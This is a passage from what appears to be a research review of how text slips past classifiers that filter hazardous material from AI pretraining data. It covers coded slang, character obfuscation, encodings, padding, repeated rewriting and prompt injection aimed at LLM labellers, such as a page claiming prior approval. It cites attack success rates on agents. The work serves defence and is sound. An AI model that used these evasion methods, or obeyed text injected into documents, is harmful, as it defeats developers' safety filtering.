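Zhu and colleagues tested both detectors on posts about drugs, weapons and sex. The table gives the share of each detector's top-ranked words that appeared on a reference list of euphemisms.

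| Subject | Zhu and colleagues, top 10 | Top 100 | Cantreader, top 10 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 50% | 36% | 0% | 10% |
| Weapons | 40% | 20% | 20% | 11% |
| Sex | 70% | 19% | 10% | 10% |

These results for Cantreader are far below the 91% precision reported by its developers, Yuan and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues couldn't reproduce the original performance even after contacting them. Part of the gap may come from scoring, because Yuan and colleagues judged each word by hand, while a fixed list counts real slang as wrong if the list omits it. When Zhu and colleagues examined ten of their own detector's supposed errors on drugs, they considered only five to be real. Still, *Covering Cracks in Content Moderation* (2025) also reports many false positives in Cantreader's output, including misspellings such as "comfused".

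Both methods produce lists of suspicious words, so they are more useful for updating a blocklist than for judging a document. They also need many examples of a code in use. Cantreader ignores any word that doesn't appear in at least 20 different contexts in both collections, so it would miss a code that occurs in only one document.

Zhu and colleagues expect their method to resist deliberate evasion fairly well, because a writer would have to change the context as well as the word, and might then lose the audience. They couldn't test this because they didn't know whether the people in their data were hiding anything or whether "pot" was simply the normal word on a drug forum.

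Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, collected 340 dogwhistles, most of them political. Dogwhistles are coded expressions with an innocent meaning for most people and another for insiders. When asked what the expressions meant, with no hints, the language model GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning in 8.5% of its answers. This rose to 54.3% when the prompt defined a dogwhistle and asked what the expression "secretly" meant. Across all the prompts, GPT-3 explained 80.3% of the dogwhistles at least once, so it had often learned a hidden meaning that it didn't give without hints.

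The same study replaced the usual names for targeted groups with dogwhistles in 237 hateful sentence templates. Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google, rated the coded sentences less toxic on average, although the rest of each sentence was just as hateful.

### How well current models recognise coded speech

Large language models recognise established slang very well but miss many unfamiliar code names. Carpenter and colleagues took 80 tweets that used slang for opioids and 80 that used the same words innocently. GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified 90% to 100% of them correctly. When the researchers replaced the slang with the names of Pokémon, average precision was 98% but average recall was only 59%, so the models missed about 33 of the 80 opioid tweets. A word list from the US Drug Enforcement Administration caught 10%.

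A tweet provides very little context, so recall might be higher on whole documents. But the researchers changed only the slang words, and they prompted the models to look for opioids. A writer who coded the whole vocabulary would leave fewer clues.

Wan and colleagues tested models on coded language from real Google Maps reviews. Some Chinese-speaking customers disguise their complaints, for example by writing the Chinese for "newspaper eat", which sounds like "not tasty" said quickly. The dataset has 7,744 reviews, 900 of them coded.

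| Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 92% | 67% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43% | 80% |

Precision would be much lower on ordinary reviews. Coded reviews make up about 12% of the dataset, but when the researchers read 5,391 restaurant reviews, they found only 19 coded ones, or 0.35%. If the test covered the whole dataset, Gemini flagged about 6% of the uncoded reviews. With the same error rate and only 0.35% of reviews coded, about one flag in 20 would be correct. The true share of correct flags is probably somewhat higher, because the dataset includes extra reviews selected for their resemblance to coded ones. A developer could use such a detector to choose documents for a closer check, but deleting everything it flagged would discard a lot of harmless text.

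Models can define coded terms more accurately when they are given examples of their use. In *IYKYK*, De Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.3 70B to define terms from two extremist forums. For terms from Incels, a misogynist forum, 44.7% of its definitions were correct when the prompt only explained the idea of in-group language, and 90.3% were correct when the prompt gave fuller instructions and ten posts containing the term. For terms from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, only 73.5% were correct with ten posts, perhaps because members use more acronyms and symbols, which are hard to infer from context.

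De Kock and colleagues also warn that removing toxic text before pretraining may leave models less able to recognise such language, though they didn't test this directly. If they are right, developers shouldn't build a document filter from a model trained only on filtered text.

Coded writing meant for a wide audience can confuse readers as well as the filter. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, studied this trade-off in algospeak, the altered spellings and substitute words that people use to avoid moderation. They wrote 20 short sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and replaced more and more of the words with algospeak. They then tested whether seven language models could detect the misinformation and, separately, restore the original words.

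Detection fell to half of the sentences at roughly two to four code words, depending on the model, while a single code word was enough to cut successful restoration to about half. Coded text may therefore become unintelligible to readers without the key before it evades the filter. But the sample was tiny, language models stood in for human readers, and a reader with the key can still recover the full meaning.

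All this evidence comes from drugs, hate speech, politics, health misinformation and customer reviews. None of these studies tested documents about biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The closest match is Zhu and colleagues' weapons data, which covers slang for items such as guns and bullets. A technical document would give a classifier more evidence than a tweet, because it is longer and contains quantities and procedures that stay the same when code names replace other terms. But its code names might appear nowhere else, so a detector would have no other examples to learn from.

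The best results come from large models, which Chen and colleagues found can be too expensive to run on a whole corpus. The two smallest models tested on Chinese reviews did worst, so a small document classifier would probably miss more coded text than the large models do.

### What would a model learn from coded text?

If many bread recipes written in the gardening code get into the training data, a model could learn the proportions, timings and temperatures, but as facts about soil and greenhouses. Those details would help someone who asks how to bake bread only if the model connected bread with the code.

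Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that such a connection can work in only one direction. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". Each fact had 30 wordings, which all put the name first for some facts and the description first for others.

| Order in training | Accuracy, same order | Accuracy, reverse order |
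|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the researchers reversed the name-first facts, the model was no more likely to produce the correct name than a random one. Larger models, more data and different training settings didn't help.

Suppose one training document says "loamcake is bread" and others explain how to make loamcake. A question about loamcake follows the order of the training text. To answer a question about bread with those facts, the model has to get from "bread" to "loamcake", which is the direction that failed in the experiment.

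This is a weak safeguard because it depends on the model having been trained on the connection in only one order, and a slang dictionary may well give both. In a less controlled test on real celebrities, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time and the celebrity from the parent 33% of the time. Berglund and colleagues also found that models easily reverse a statement when it is in the prompt. A user who knows the code could therefore state it in the question, or ask about loamcake by that name.

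The effect also depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learns by predicting the next word, with GLM, which learns by filling in gaps. Llama scored 0% on one reversal task and GLM about 80%, and a new fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens, but that training on text in both forward and reverse order does much to resolve it. These experiments are two or three years old, so they are weak evidence of how strong the effect is in the latest models.

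A model may also learn a code without anyone stating the key. Cantreader could compare word meanings because words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, and a language model can learn from context in much the same way. Mendelsohn and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 learned dogwhistles either from extremist posts or from articles explaining the terms. A widely used code is therefore easier for a filter to catch, but also easier for a model to understand. If only a handful of documents use a private code, a model would probably learn little from them that a user who doesn't know the code could retrieve.

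Tests of dangerous knowledge could miss what a model has learned under code names. WMDP's questions use standard terms, so a model might fail them but answer correctly when the same questions use the code names. A developer could then wrongly conclude that the filter had worked. To measure this risk safely, a developer could train a small model on bread recipes written in gardening terms, then ask it about bread in plain terms, in the gardening terms, and in plain terms with a key to the code in the prompt.

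## Can encoded or character-altered text pass a filter, and would a model learn from it?

Obfuscation changes the characters that spell a word, whereas a code name replaces the whole word with another. The characters sometimes change by accident, as when a program opens a file with the wrong settings.

Small changes matter because classifiers built on language models process text as tokens rather than letters. Software called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and gives the model a number for each one. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) describes a widely used method, byte-pair encoding, which starts with very short strings and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. Common words become single tokens, and rare strings stay split into several.

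Here is a harmless sentence before and after a change in spacing:

> Knead the dough for ten minutes.
>
> Kn ead the do ugh for ten min utes.

A person can still read the second version, but a blocklist containing "knead" and "dough" matches neither word, so a two-stage filter would keep the page. If the page did reach the classifier, the input might contain the tokens "do" and "ugh" instead of a token for "dough", and those mostly occur in text unrelated to bread. A badly converted PDF can have the same effect.

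Other changes are harder to see. Computers store each character as a number, and letters from different alphabets can look identical but have different numbers. Invisible formatting characters can also split a word in two. An encoding rewrites the whole text by a rule, so few or none of the original tokens remain.

### How much classifiers lose

In *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues rebuilt seven hate-speech classifiers from earlier papers and automatically altered the hateful texts in their test sets. Five classifiers took whole words as input and two took short runs of characters. The table shows their average F1 scores on hateful text before and after retraining on altered examples.

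| Classifiers | Unaltered text | Typos | Typos, after retraining | Added spaces | Added spaces, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two character-based | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Five word-based | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.54 |

The word-based classifiers lost more because they treat every word outside their vocabulary as the same unknown word. A misspelling still contains many of the original character sequences, which the character-based classifiers could use. Retraining recovered most of the loss, but it did not help the word-based classifiers when the researchers removed all the spaces, because that turned each text into one long unknown word.

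Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, studied text changes that readers can't see or would hardly notice. They used a search program to make up to five changes to each of 250 toxic sentences from Wikipedia discussions, guided by the scores from a toxicity classifier published by IBM. Three of the four kinds of change cut the classifier's performance by up to 75%. Invisible characters had no effect, probably because the classifier's tokenizer ignores them. Since the program searched for the most damaging changes to each sentence, these results are closer to worst-case than average-case recall.

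Classifiers of the type used in document filters still have this weakness. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a detector of AI-written text built on RoBERTa, a small language model. The detector caught every unaltered sample, but only 87% when look-alikes replaced 5% of the characters and 59% when they replaced 20%. Replacing more characters made no further difference. But in *Attacking Neural Text Detectors* (2020), whose method the newer study follows, the most damaging substitution cut a RoBERTa detector's recall to 0.26%. Recall can therefore vary widely for the same kind of alteration, depending on which letters are replaced.

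Accidental damage can be just as serious. In *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026), deleting 15% of the characters in tweets lowered a RoBERTa classifier's F1 from about 97% to 76%. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) trained HateBERT on disguised Korean text, but the model still misclassified 27% to 36% of examples, depending on the kind of disguise. Inserted symbols and changes to spacing and syllables caused the most errors. HateBERT was a poor starting point for Korean, though, because it was pretrained on English Reddit posts.

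Large current models handle altered text better, but not perfectly. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on Chinese posts with characters rebuilt from their parts or from similar symbols. Two annotators could identify the original character 99% of the time. After these changes, the models missed 6.1 percentage points more of the harmful posts and wrongly flagged 4.7 points more of the others. When the researchers altered the whole text rather than selected parts, misses rose by 12.5 points. With a warning about altered characters, the models kept only 1 to 1.5 points more of their correct decisions.

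Some of this may reflect borderline cases. The models reversed 24.3% of their correct decisions, but accuracy fell by only 5 points, so many wrong decisions must have become right. The annotators also disagreed fairly often about which posts were harmful.

### Undoing the changes

The easiest countermeasure is normalization, which converts variants of a character to one standard form. It has to run before the blocklist, or the blocklist will miss the altered terms. Ordinary Unicode normalization merges the different ways of storing a letter such as "é", and a stronger version also converts decorative letters to plain ones. Neither converts a Cyrillic letter to the Latin letter it resembles, because they are different letters, so catching those substitutions requires a separate table of look-alikes.

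Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested text normalization on a small Polish safety classifier. Character changes cut the classifier's average F1 across five categories from 0.496 to 0.405. A normalizer recovered 6.9 of the 9.1 points lost and completely undid the look-alike letter substitutions. It helped even though the classifier had already been trained on text with typos and look-alikes.

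Boucher and colleagues tried a more general fix on a translation system: they turned the text into an image and read it back with character-recognition software. This stopped every attack based on invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those based on look-alike characters. But the software sometimes misread ordinary text, which lowered the system's translation score by 6.2%. Doing this for hundreds of millions of web pages would also take a lot of computation.

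Normalization can damage harmless text. The stronger form of Unicode normalization turns "10²" into "102", which changes the meaning of a mathematical expression, and changing a character in a program can break it. Persian spelling uses an invisible character inside some words, so removing it would misspell them. In Polish, "łaska" means grace and "laska" means a walking stick, so a table that removed the stroke from "ł" would merge them. A developer can avoid most of this damage by scoring a normalized copy of each document and training on the original, though a damaged copy may still get the wrong score.

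Repairing spelling is harder than replacing characters, especially in languages with less software support. *Automatic Correction of Writing Anomalies in Hausa Texts* (2025) compared models on original, damaged and automatically corrected text in Hausa, a West African language. F1 for finding names fell from 0.64 to 0.19 on the damaged text and recovered only to 0.37 after correction. Accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 73% to 64%, then rose to 66%. A hazard filter would probably make more mistakes on damaged text too, even after correction.

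Normalization can't recover fully encoded text, but standard encodings follow published rules, so software can look for strings in those formats, decode them and send any readable result to the filter. Most encoded strings on web pages are harmless, such as images and security keys, and the filter can skip them because they don't decode into sentences.

The developer may not need a long list of decoders. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) found, using harmless text, that models could decrypt only text encrypted with methods that occur in pretraining data. Guo et al., in *All Code, No Thought*, found that models reason better in ciphers that are more common in that data. An encoding too obscure for the developer to include is therefore likely to be hard for the model to decode.

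### Flagging text that looks wrong

A developer can also look for text that a language model finds improbable, without knowing how anyone altered it. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token, given the tokens before it).

Perplexity is higher when tokens are harder to predict. Zychlinski and Kainan measured it with three small language models and found that perplexity alone didn't clearly separate encoded prompts from ordinary English. This may be because ordinary text can also be hard to predict, while some encodings are so repetitive that a model predicts them easily.

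The average number of characters per token worked much better. A tokenizer has whole-word tokens for English but must split encoded text into fragments. In one example, 613 characters of English took 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a simple cipher, the same passage took 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The best threshold for that tokenizer was about 2.9 characters per token. Across roughly 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each, this measure distinguished plain from encoded text with over 99% accuracy, using four different tokenizers. It adds almost no computation, since developers have to tokenize the corpus anyway.

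That accuracy still allows many false alarms on a web crawl. If half of a test set is encoded, a filter with 99.6% accuracy could still flag 0.8% of the ordinary text. At that rate, it would flag more than 3 million of the 410 million web documents in *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers tested only prompts. Source code, tables and lists of part numbers may also break into short tokens.

The measure fails on Chinese and Arabic, which some tokenizers also split into short pieces. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest using a second tokenizer to identify such scripts first, but they didn't test encoded text in those scripts. A page with only a few altered words would have a nearly normal average. For mixed text, they propose averaging over a short window that moves through the document.

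A developer should use these measures to send pages for decoding or closer checks rather than to delete them. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about moderation, noting that dialect, mixed scripts and creative typography aren't harmful in themselves.

### What ordinary cleaning removes first

A page that passes the hazard filter won't necessarily reach the model, because developers also clean web crawls for other reasons. The first step is text extraction, which is meant to keep a page's main text and drop menus, scripts and advertisements. It may also drop long encoded strings, along with tables and code samples that a developer would rather keep.

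Next, a language identifier estimates which language the page is in, often from short runs of letters. A fully enciphered page lacks English letter patterns, so a filter for an English corpus would probably exclude it. In *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026), even a large model, Gemma 4, recognised the language of plain text only 64% of the time across 127 languages, and never after encipherment. A strict language filter also removes harmless pages that mix languages or use a dialect, and minority languages are easy to misidentify.

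Quality scoring then favours pages that resemble well-edited reference text. Heavy misspelling lowers a page's score, whether the writer was hiding something or writing in a second language.

Cleaning is less likely to remove pages with light damage. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a report on a corpus of old Polish texts, used simple checks that flagged 1.83% of words in scanned documents and 0.26% in clean ones. No document was mostly noise, so the developers removed bad lines instead of whole documents. On an altered web page, the same approach might remove some of the disguised lines and leave the rest. The checks flagged features such as digits attached to letters and capitals mid-word, which also occur in "B12" and "JavaScript".

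Cleaning is also incomplete. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) note in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* that developers often lack the computing resources to remove all garbled text, and point to nonsense in the Chinese text used to build GPT-4o's tokenizer. Before relying on cleaning as a safeguard, a developer would need to run altered stand-in documents through the whole pipeline and count how many remain.

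### Can a model learn from what the filter can't read?

If a disguise makes text unreadable to the filter, the model may not be able to use it either. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, where they pretrained models on two copies of English. Both copies split text into the same tokens, but each token had a different number in each copy, so to the model these were two languages with no tokens in common.

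The researchers added 2,048 invented facts to the training text, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared between 0 and about 1,000 times in each copy, in varied wording. They then asked multiple-choice questions and calculated how much reading a fact in one copy helped the model answer in the other:

transfer = 100% × accuracy gained per exposure in the other copy ÷ accuracy gained per exposure in the same copy.

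| Relationship between the two copies | Transfer |
|---|---|
| No shared tokens, 360 million parameters | −2.6% |
| No shared tokens, 7 billion parameters | −1.5% |
| 20% of each token's representation shared | 8.6% |
| 50% of each token's representation shared | 82.7% |

The small negative values mean there was essentially no transfer. The models learned both copies, but the facts they learned from one did not help with the other. By analogy, a model could read a bread recipe in cipher many times and still be unable to answer a plain-English question about bread.

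The analogy isn't exact. Half of the training text was in each copy, so the model had far more text to learn from than it would with a rare cipher. A real cipher also breaks words into irregular fragments, which should make learning harder. But encoding might leave numbers and punctuation unchanged, and the web contains explanations of common ciphers with worked examples. These could give the model some of the links that the experiment removed.

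An equal split between the copies may also be unusually bad for transfer. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, trained small models on copies of English in different proportions. When one copy made up 10% of the text, the model learned it about as well as if it had seen twice as much. Training on the common copy therefore helped the model learn the rare one, and this effect grew with larger models and longer training.

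For hazardous text, the important transfer is in the other direction, from rare encoded pages to plain language, and the results showed no benefit there. The model predicted the common copy exactly as well as a model trained on that copy alone. If everything learned from the rare copy had carried over, the effect would have been like training on 11% more text. But the test measured general text prediction, so it could have missed a few facts that did carry over.

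Models do badly with other strong disguises too. *Rashid* (2026) found that language models couldn't undo an arbitrary letter substitution even with step-by-step instructions. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) found that models had a small but consistent ability to work out substitutions from examples in the prompt, which is an easier setting than pretraining. In *Can Small Language Models Learn, Unlearn, and Retain Noise Patterns?* (2024), small models fine-tuned on character-flipped text answered at most 6.4% of questions correctly, though most could write grammatical sentences in flipped form. *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024) reports that models learned nothing from text compressed with arithmetic coding.

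A developer might not notice encoded pages in a corpus, because training results can look normal despite them. Ru and colleagues replaced up to 20% of a small model's training data with random tokens, and its error in predicting clean text rose by only about 1%. The model barely learned the noise itself, so pages a model can't read are mostly a waste of computation.

### Where the filter can be weaker than the model

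The risk is greatest for light alterations. A few misspelled or respaced terms can make a small classifier miss a page, while a large language model has been pretrained on many typos and can use the rest of the sentence as context. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular chatbots correctly interpret many look-alike characters, though not all. The copies of English also shared knowledge well once half of each token's representation was the same. This suggests that a model can learn from altered text without recognising it perfectly, though it doesn't show what share of characters a writer could change before learning fails.

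Common encodings could leave a similar gap if the filter has no decoder. Large models can often decode such text in a prompt, but that doesn't show they can learn facts from encoded pages during pretraining and later use those facts in plain language. The results on copied English suggest they mostly can't.

Normalization handles look-alike and invisible characters, and a short list of decoders handles common encodings. Misspellings and broken spacing are harder because no fixed table can reverse them all. A developer can address these by training the classifier on altered documents and having the blocklist flag near matches, though flagging near matches sends more harmless pages to the classifier. The filter also needs updating as models improve, since a newer model may be able to read text that an older one couldn't.

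## What happens when a document is written to fool a particular classifier?

A translation or a misspelling gets past a filter only if it happens to change something the classifier relies on. A writer who knows something about the classifier can target those features directly and keep only the changes that lower the score. How well this works depends largely on how much the writer knows.

### What the writer may know

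A writer who knows only what a filter is meant to remove can still make a sensible guess about which words will lower a page's score. If the filter removes pages about baking, words that are common on gardening pages and rare on baking pages will probably lower it.

A writer can test drafts on a similar public classifier and hope the results carry over to the real filter. Querying the real filter works better, because its outputs show which drafts pass. A writer who has the filter's weights can calculate how much each word affects the score.

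In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how much some of this knowledge helped spammers. They trained two filters on messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Each filter adds up a weight for every word, positive if typical of spam and negative if typical of legitimate email, and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. A spammer can lower the total by adding words typical of legitimate email. The table shows how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through.

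| What the spammer uses | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies in public text and public spam | 112 words | 149 words |
| 3,000 to 4,300 queries to the filter | 59 words | 20 words |
| 62,000 to 69,000 queries to the filter | 29 words | 9 words |

Attackers who could not query the filter depended partly on luck. Using a word list based on Reuters news, they had to add 112 words to a message to beat the naive Bayes filter and 735 to beat the other filter. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because so many spammers were already using them.

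On ordinary email, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam at the same rate of false alarms. But a spammer who could query it needed only about a third as many words to get past it, because it gave some individual words very large weights. A filter can therefore have better average-case recall than another but worse worst-case recall. A related paper by Lowd and Meek, *Adversarial Learning*, gave efficient methods for learning enough about additive filters like these to attack them.

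Spammers can test an email filter by opening an account and sending it thousands of messages, but a writer trying to fool the filter of an unreleased corpus gets almost no feedback. The writer has to publish a page, wait for a crawl and a training run, and then ask the finished model about the page's content. If the model can't answer, the filter or ordinary cleaning may have removed the page, or the model may have been trained on it without learning much. Even a clear answer would amount to only one query of the filter per training run.

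An open-source filter reveals far more to someone trying to evade it. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtering code, and anyone with a working copy of a filter can query it as often as they like without being noticed. If the filtered corpus is published, a writer can also look up which pages the filter kept. But keeping a filter secret stops other researchers from checking and reusing it. One compromise is to publish the method but train a private version on different examples, so the writer has only a similar classifier to practise on.

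### Spam filtering as a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game in which each side has costs and rewards. In their experiments, the spammer earned 20 points for each message that got through and paid one point for each word added or replaced, so up to 20 changes were worth making. The spammer's best move is to find the cheapest changes that satisfy

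total drop in score ≥ amount by which the message exceeds the threshold.

For each message that looks innocent, the filter then estimates how likely it is that a spammer started with an obvious spam message and changed it into this one. If that is likely enough, the filter blocks the message.

The researchers tried this on 481 spam messages sent to a linguistics mailing list, mixed with 2,412 legitimate ones.

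| Spammer's changes | Missed by the standard filter | Missed by the filter that anticipates changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not reported |
| Adding innocent words | 481 | 93 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words to documents cut the standard filter's recall from 80% to zero, but designing the filter to anticipate the added words brought recall back to 80%. When synonyms were substituted instead, the same approach brought recall back only to 66%. Synonym substitution is the closer comparison for hazardous text because it can remove the telltale words as well as dilute them.

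These results assume that each side knows the other's costs, and that the spammer doesn't know the filter has adapted. When Dalvi and colleagues simulated repeated rounds of adding words, the game never settled. Once spammers had overused an innocent word, the filter stopped treating it as innocent. Spammers then dropped the word, and it became useful to them again.

A developer filtering a corpus has the advantage of acting after the writer. The pages are already in the crawl when the filter runs, so the writer has to guess how a future filter will work. But the developer also has to guess how writers will disguise their text, and the filter's designers can prepare it only for the changes they have thought of.

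The only effective remedy Lowd and Meek found was to retrain the filter often. Padding chosen by querying the filter reduced the amount of spam blocked by anywhere from 63% to more than 99%. After retraining on padded messages, both filters again blocked about as much spam as before. But the test messages used the same word lists as the retraining messages, so this showed only that the filters could recover from a known attack. Spam filters also get a steady supply of new examples from users who report spam. Nobody reports the pages that a training corpus filter missed, so its developer would have to write the attacks.

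### Padding and the worst chunk

Padding works on these spam filters because innocent words in one part of a message offset suspicious words in another. The *Deep Ignorance* filter resists padding because harmless text can't reduce the number of listed terms its blocklist counts, and because its classifier judges a long document by its highest-scoring chunk.

For example, suppose a document has ten chunks. One contains a bread recipe and scores 0.08, and the other nine are about gardening and score 0.001 each. The average is 0.0089, so a filter that used the average would keep the document at the *Deep Ignorance* threshold of 0.0105. A filter that used the highest chunk score would remove it, however many gardening chunks the writer added.

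*A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) tested a similar rule on email. The filter split each message into parts and blocked the whole message if any part looked like spam. The table compares recall for two ways of splitting messages with recall for an ordinary filter that scores each message as a whole.

| Method | No padding | 500 innocent words added to half of the spam | Most damaging words added to all spam |
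|---|---|---|---|
| Whole message | 98.6% | 56.7% | 5.7% |
| Split into top and bottom halves | 97.2% | 67.3% | 41.6% |
| Split by type of word | 96.3% | 92.7% | 74.3% |

The first two columns show results with precision fixed at 90%. In the last column, the spammer added padding with perfect knowledge of the training data and the words the filter used. Precision fell too, to 77% for the best method and 11% for the whole-message filter. The researchers considered every filter defeated for practical purposes.

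Splitting a message in half helps only when the spam and the padding are in different halves. Splitting by type of word puts spam-like words in one group and innocent words in another, so the padding can't dilute the spam wherever the padding appears. Scoring a document in chunks has the same weakness as splitting in half. A chunk of 8,192 tokens is roughly 6,000 words, so a short hazardous recipe could share its chunk with a dozen pages about gardening. Shorter, overlapping chunks would separate the two better, but would take more computation and probably flag more harmless pages.

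A filter could also ignore innocent words. Jorgensen and colleagues tried this, and padding then had no effect, but recall never exceeded 76%. Innocent words are often good evidence of what a page is about. A page that mentions both "flour" and "wallpaper", for example, is probably about making paste.

### What if the writer keeps trying?

Suppose a filter catches 98% of rewritten documents, so each rewrite has a 2% chance of passing. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 rewrites passes is

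1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

On average two of them pass, so a recall of 98% gives little protection against a writer who can make 100 independent attempts.

Rewrites of one document share its subject, its facts and usually much of its vocabulary, so real attempts aren't independent. If the classifier catches one version, it will probably catch the next. Suppose 10% of documents are easy to disguise, so that each rewrite passes 20% of the time, and rewrites of the other 90% never pass. The average pass rate is still 2%, but a randomly chosen document now has only about a 10% chance of getting through in 100 attempts. Classifiers with the same average recall can therefore differ greatly in how well they stop persistent writers. Repeated tries do help in practice, though, as Pinneri and Louizos's paraphrase experiments showed.

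A writer with a copy of the filter can test 100 versions of a document privately and publish only the one that passes. Without a copy, the writer has to publish all 100, and developers may remove many of them because they routinely filter out near-duplicate pages. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, used a deduplicated version of their web corpus.

The result depends on whether deduplication or filtering comes first. If deduplication comes first and treats all 100 versions as copies, it keeps one without regard to the filter, and that version has a 2% chance of passing. If the filter runs first, deduplication only chooses among the versions that passed, so the chance that at least one gets through stays at 87%, assuming the attempts are independent. A stricter rule that removed every near-copy of any flagged page would almost certainly remove the whole group, but one false alarm could also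 delete many harmless pages.

Deduplication usually works by matching wording, so it misses versions that share a meaning but few phrases. Those versions are also likely to pass or fail the filter most independently of one another. Grouping pages by meaning could catch more of them, but it might also group a hazardous page with harmless ones on the same subject.

### Text addressed to the labeller

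A large language model can judge a document's meaning better than a word-counting filter, but using one as a labeller creates another weakness, prompt injection. The model receives the developer's instructions and the document in one prompt, so the document can include text addressed to the model, such as a claim that someone has already approved the page.

A small classifier such as ModernBERT doesn't follow instructions, so it processes such a passage like any other text. But in *Deep Ignorance*, ModernBERT was trained partly on Llama 3.3 70B's labels, so a passage that misled Llama could still affect it.

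The available measurements come from AI agents that carry out tasks, where the danger is a harmful action rather than a wrong label. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, tested an agent based on GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, a set of tasks such as banking and travel booking. Without a defence, standard attacks hidden in the text the agent read succeeded 59.6% of the time. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and Liu and colleagues note that the best models are increasingly good at recognising such text. But those models are expensive, so a developer labelling millions of pages has a strong reason to use a cheaper one.

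Liu and colleagues built a detector that checks whether each sentence fits its surroundings. It converts text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, written φ, and calculates

effect of a sentence = φ(request + whole text) − φ(request + text without the sentence).

A small classifier uses this difference and the numbers for the sentence alone to decide whether the sentence is malicious. The standard attacks never succeeded against this detector or against PIGuard, an earlier one. When another model rewrote the attacks in response to failures, they succeeded 8.0% of the time against this detector and 26.7% of the time against PIGuard.

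A developer could run a similar detector before the labeller and send suspicious pages for a closer check. Deleting them automatically would remove many harmless pages about AI that contain example instructions. Comparing the labeller's answers with those of a small classifier would also help, because text that causes errors in one may not affect the other.

### Does training on attacks help?

Adversarial training means finding examples that a classifier gets wrong, adding them to its training data with the right labels, and repeating the process. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, tried it on a harmless task. Their classifier had to block any short-story continuation in which a character was injured.

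After training a first version of the classifier, the researchers attacked it in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased the successful examples. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The highlighting required access to the classifier's weights. The table shows the average time contractors needed to find a new failure.

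| | Original classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the work needed to fool the classifiers, but attackers still succeeded. The improvement did not show up on the ordinary test set. At thresholds strict enough to flag about a quarter of harmless continuations, the classifiers missed two or three of 2,447 injuries (99.9% recall) both before and after training.

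Some of the benefit carried over to attacks the classifier hadn't trained on. Training on the handwritten and paraphrased examples also made tool-assisted attacks slower to find. The remaining failures were usually milder, such as an implied death instead of a lost hand. But when the researchers ran their own attacks, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had, partly because they used different strategies, so a classifier that resists one group of attackers may still be weak against another.

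In the same experiment, examples that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier versions nearly as often, but the final classifier resisted examples aimed at the earlier ones. Practising on a public filter may therefore not help an attacker much against a similar private one that has had more adversarial training.

Liu and colleagues gave their detector a harder test with unseen attacks. A language model rewrote each malicious instruction up to three times in each of seven styles, without checking which versions fooled the detector. They trained the detector on these rewrites, then tested it against a different model that used the results of each attempt to revise its attacks over six rounds. The table shows how often these adaptive attacks succeeded and how many tasks the agent completed without an attack. AgentDyn is a benchmark with longer tasks, and none of the detector's training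 examples came from it.

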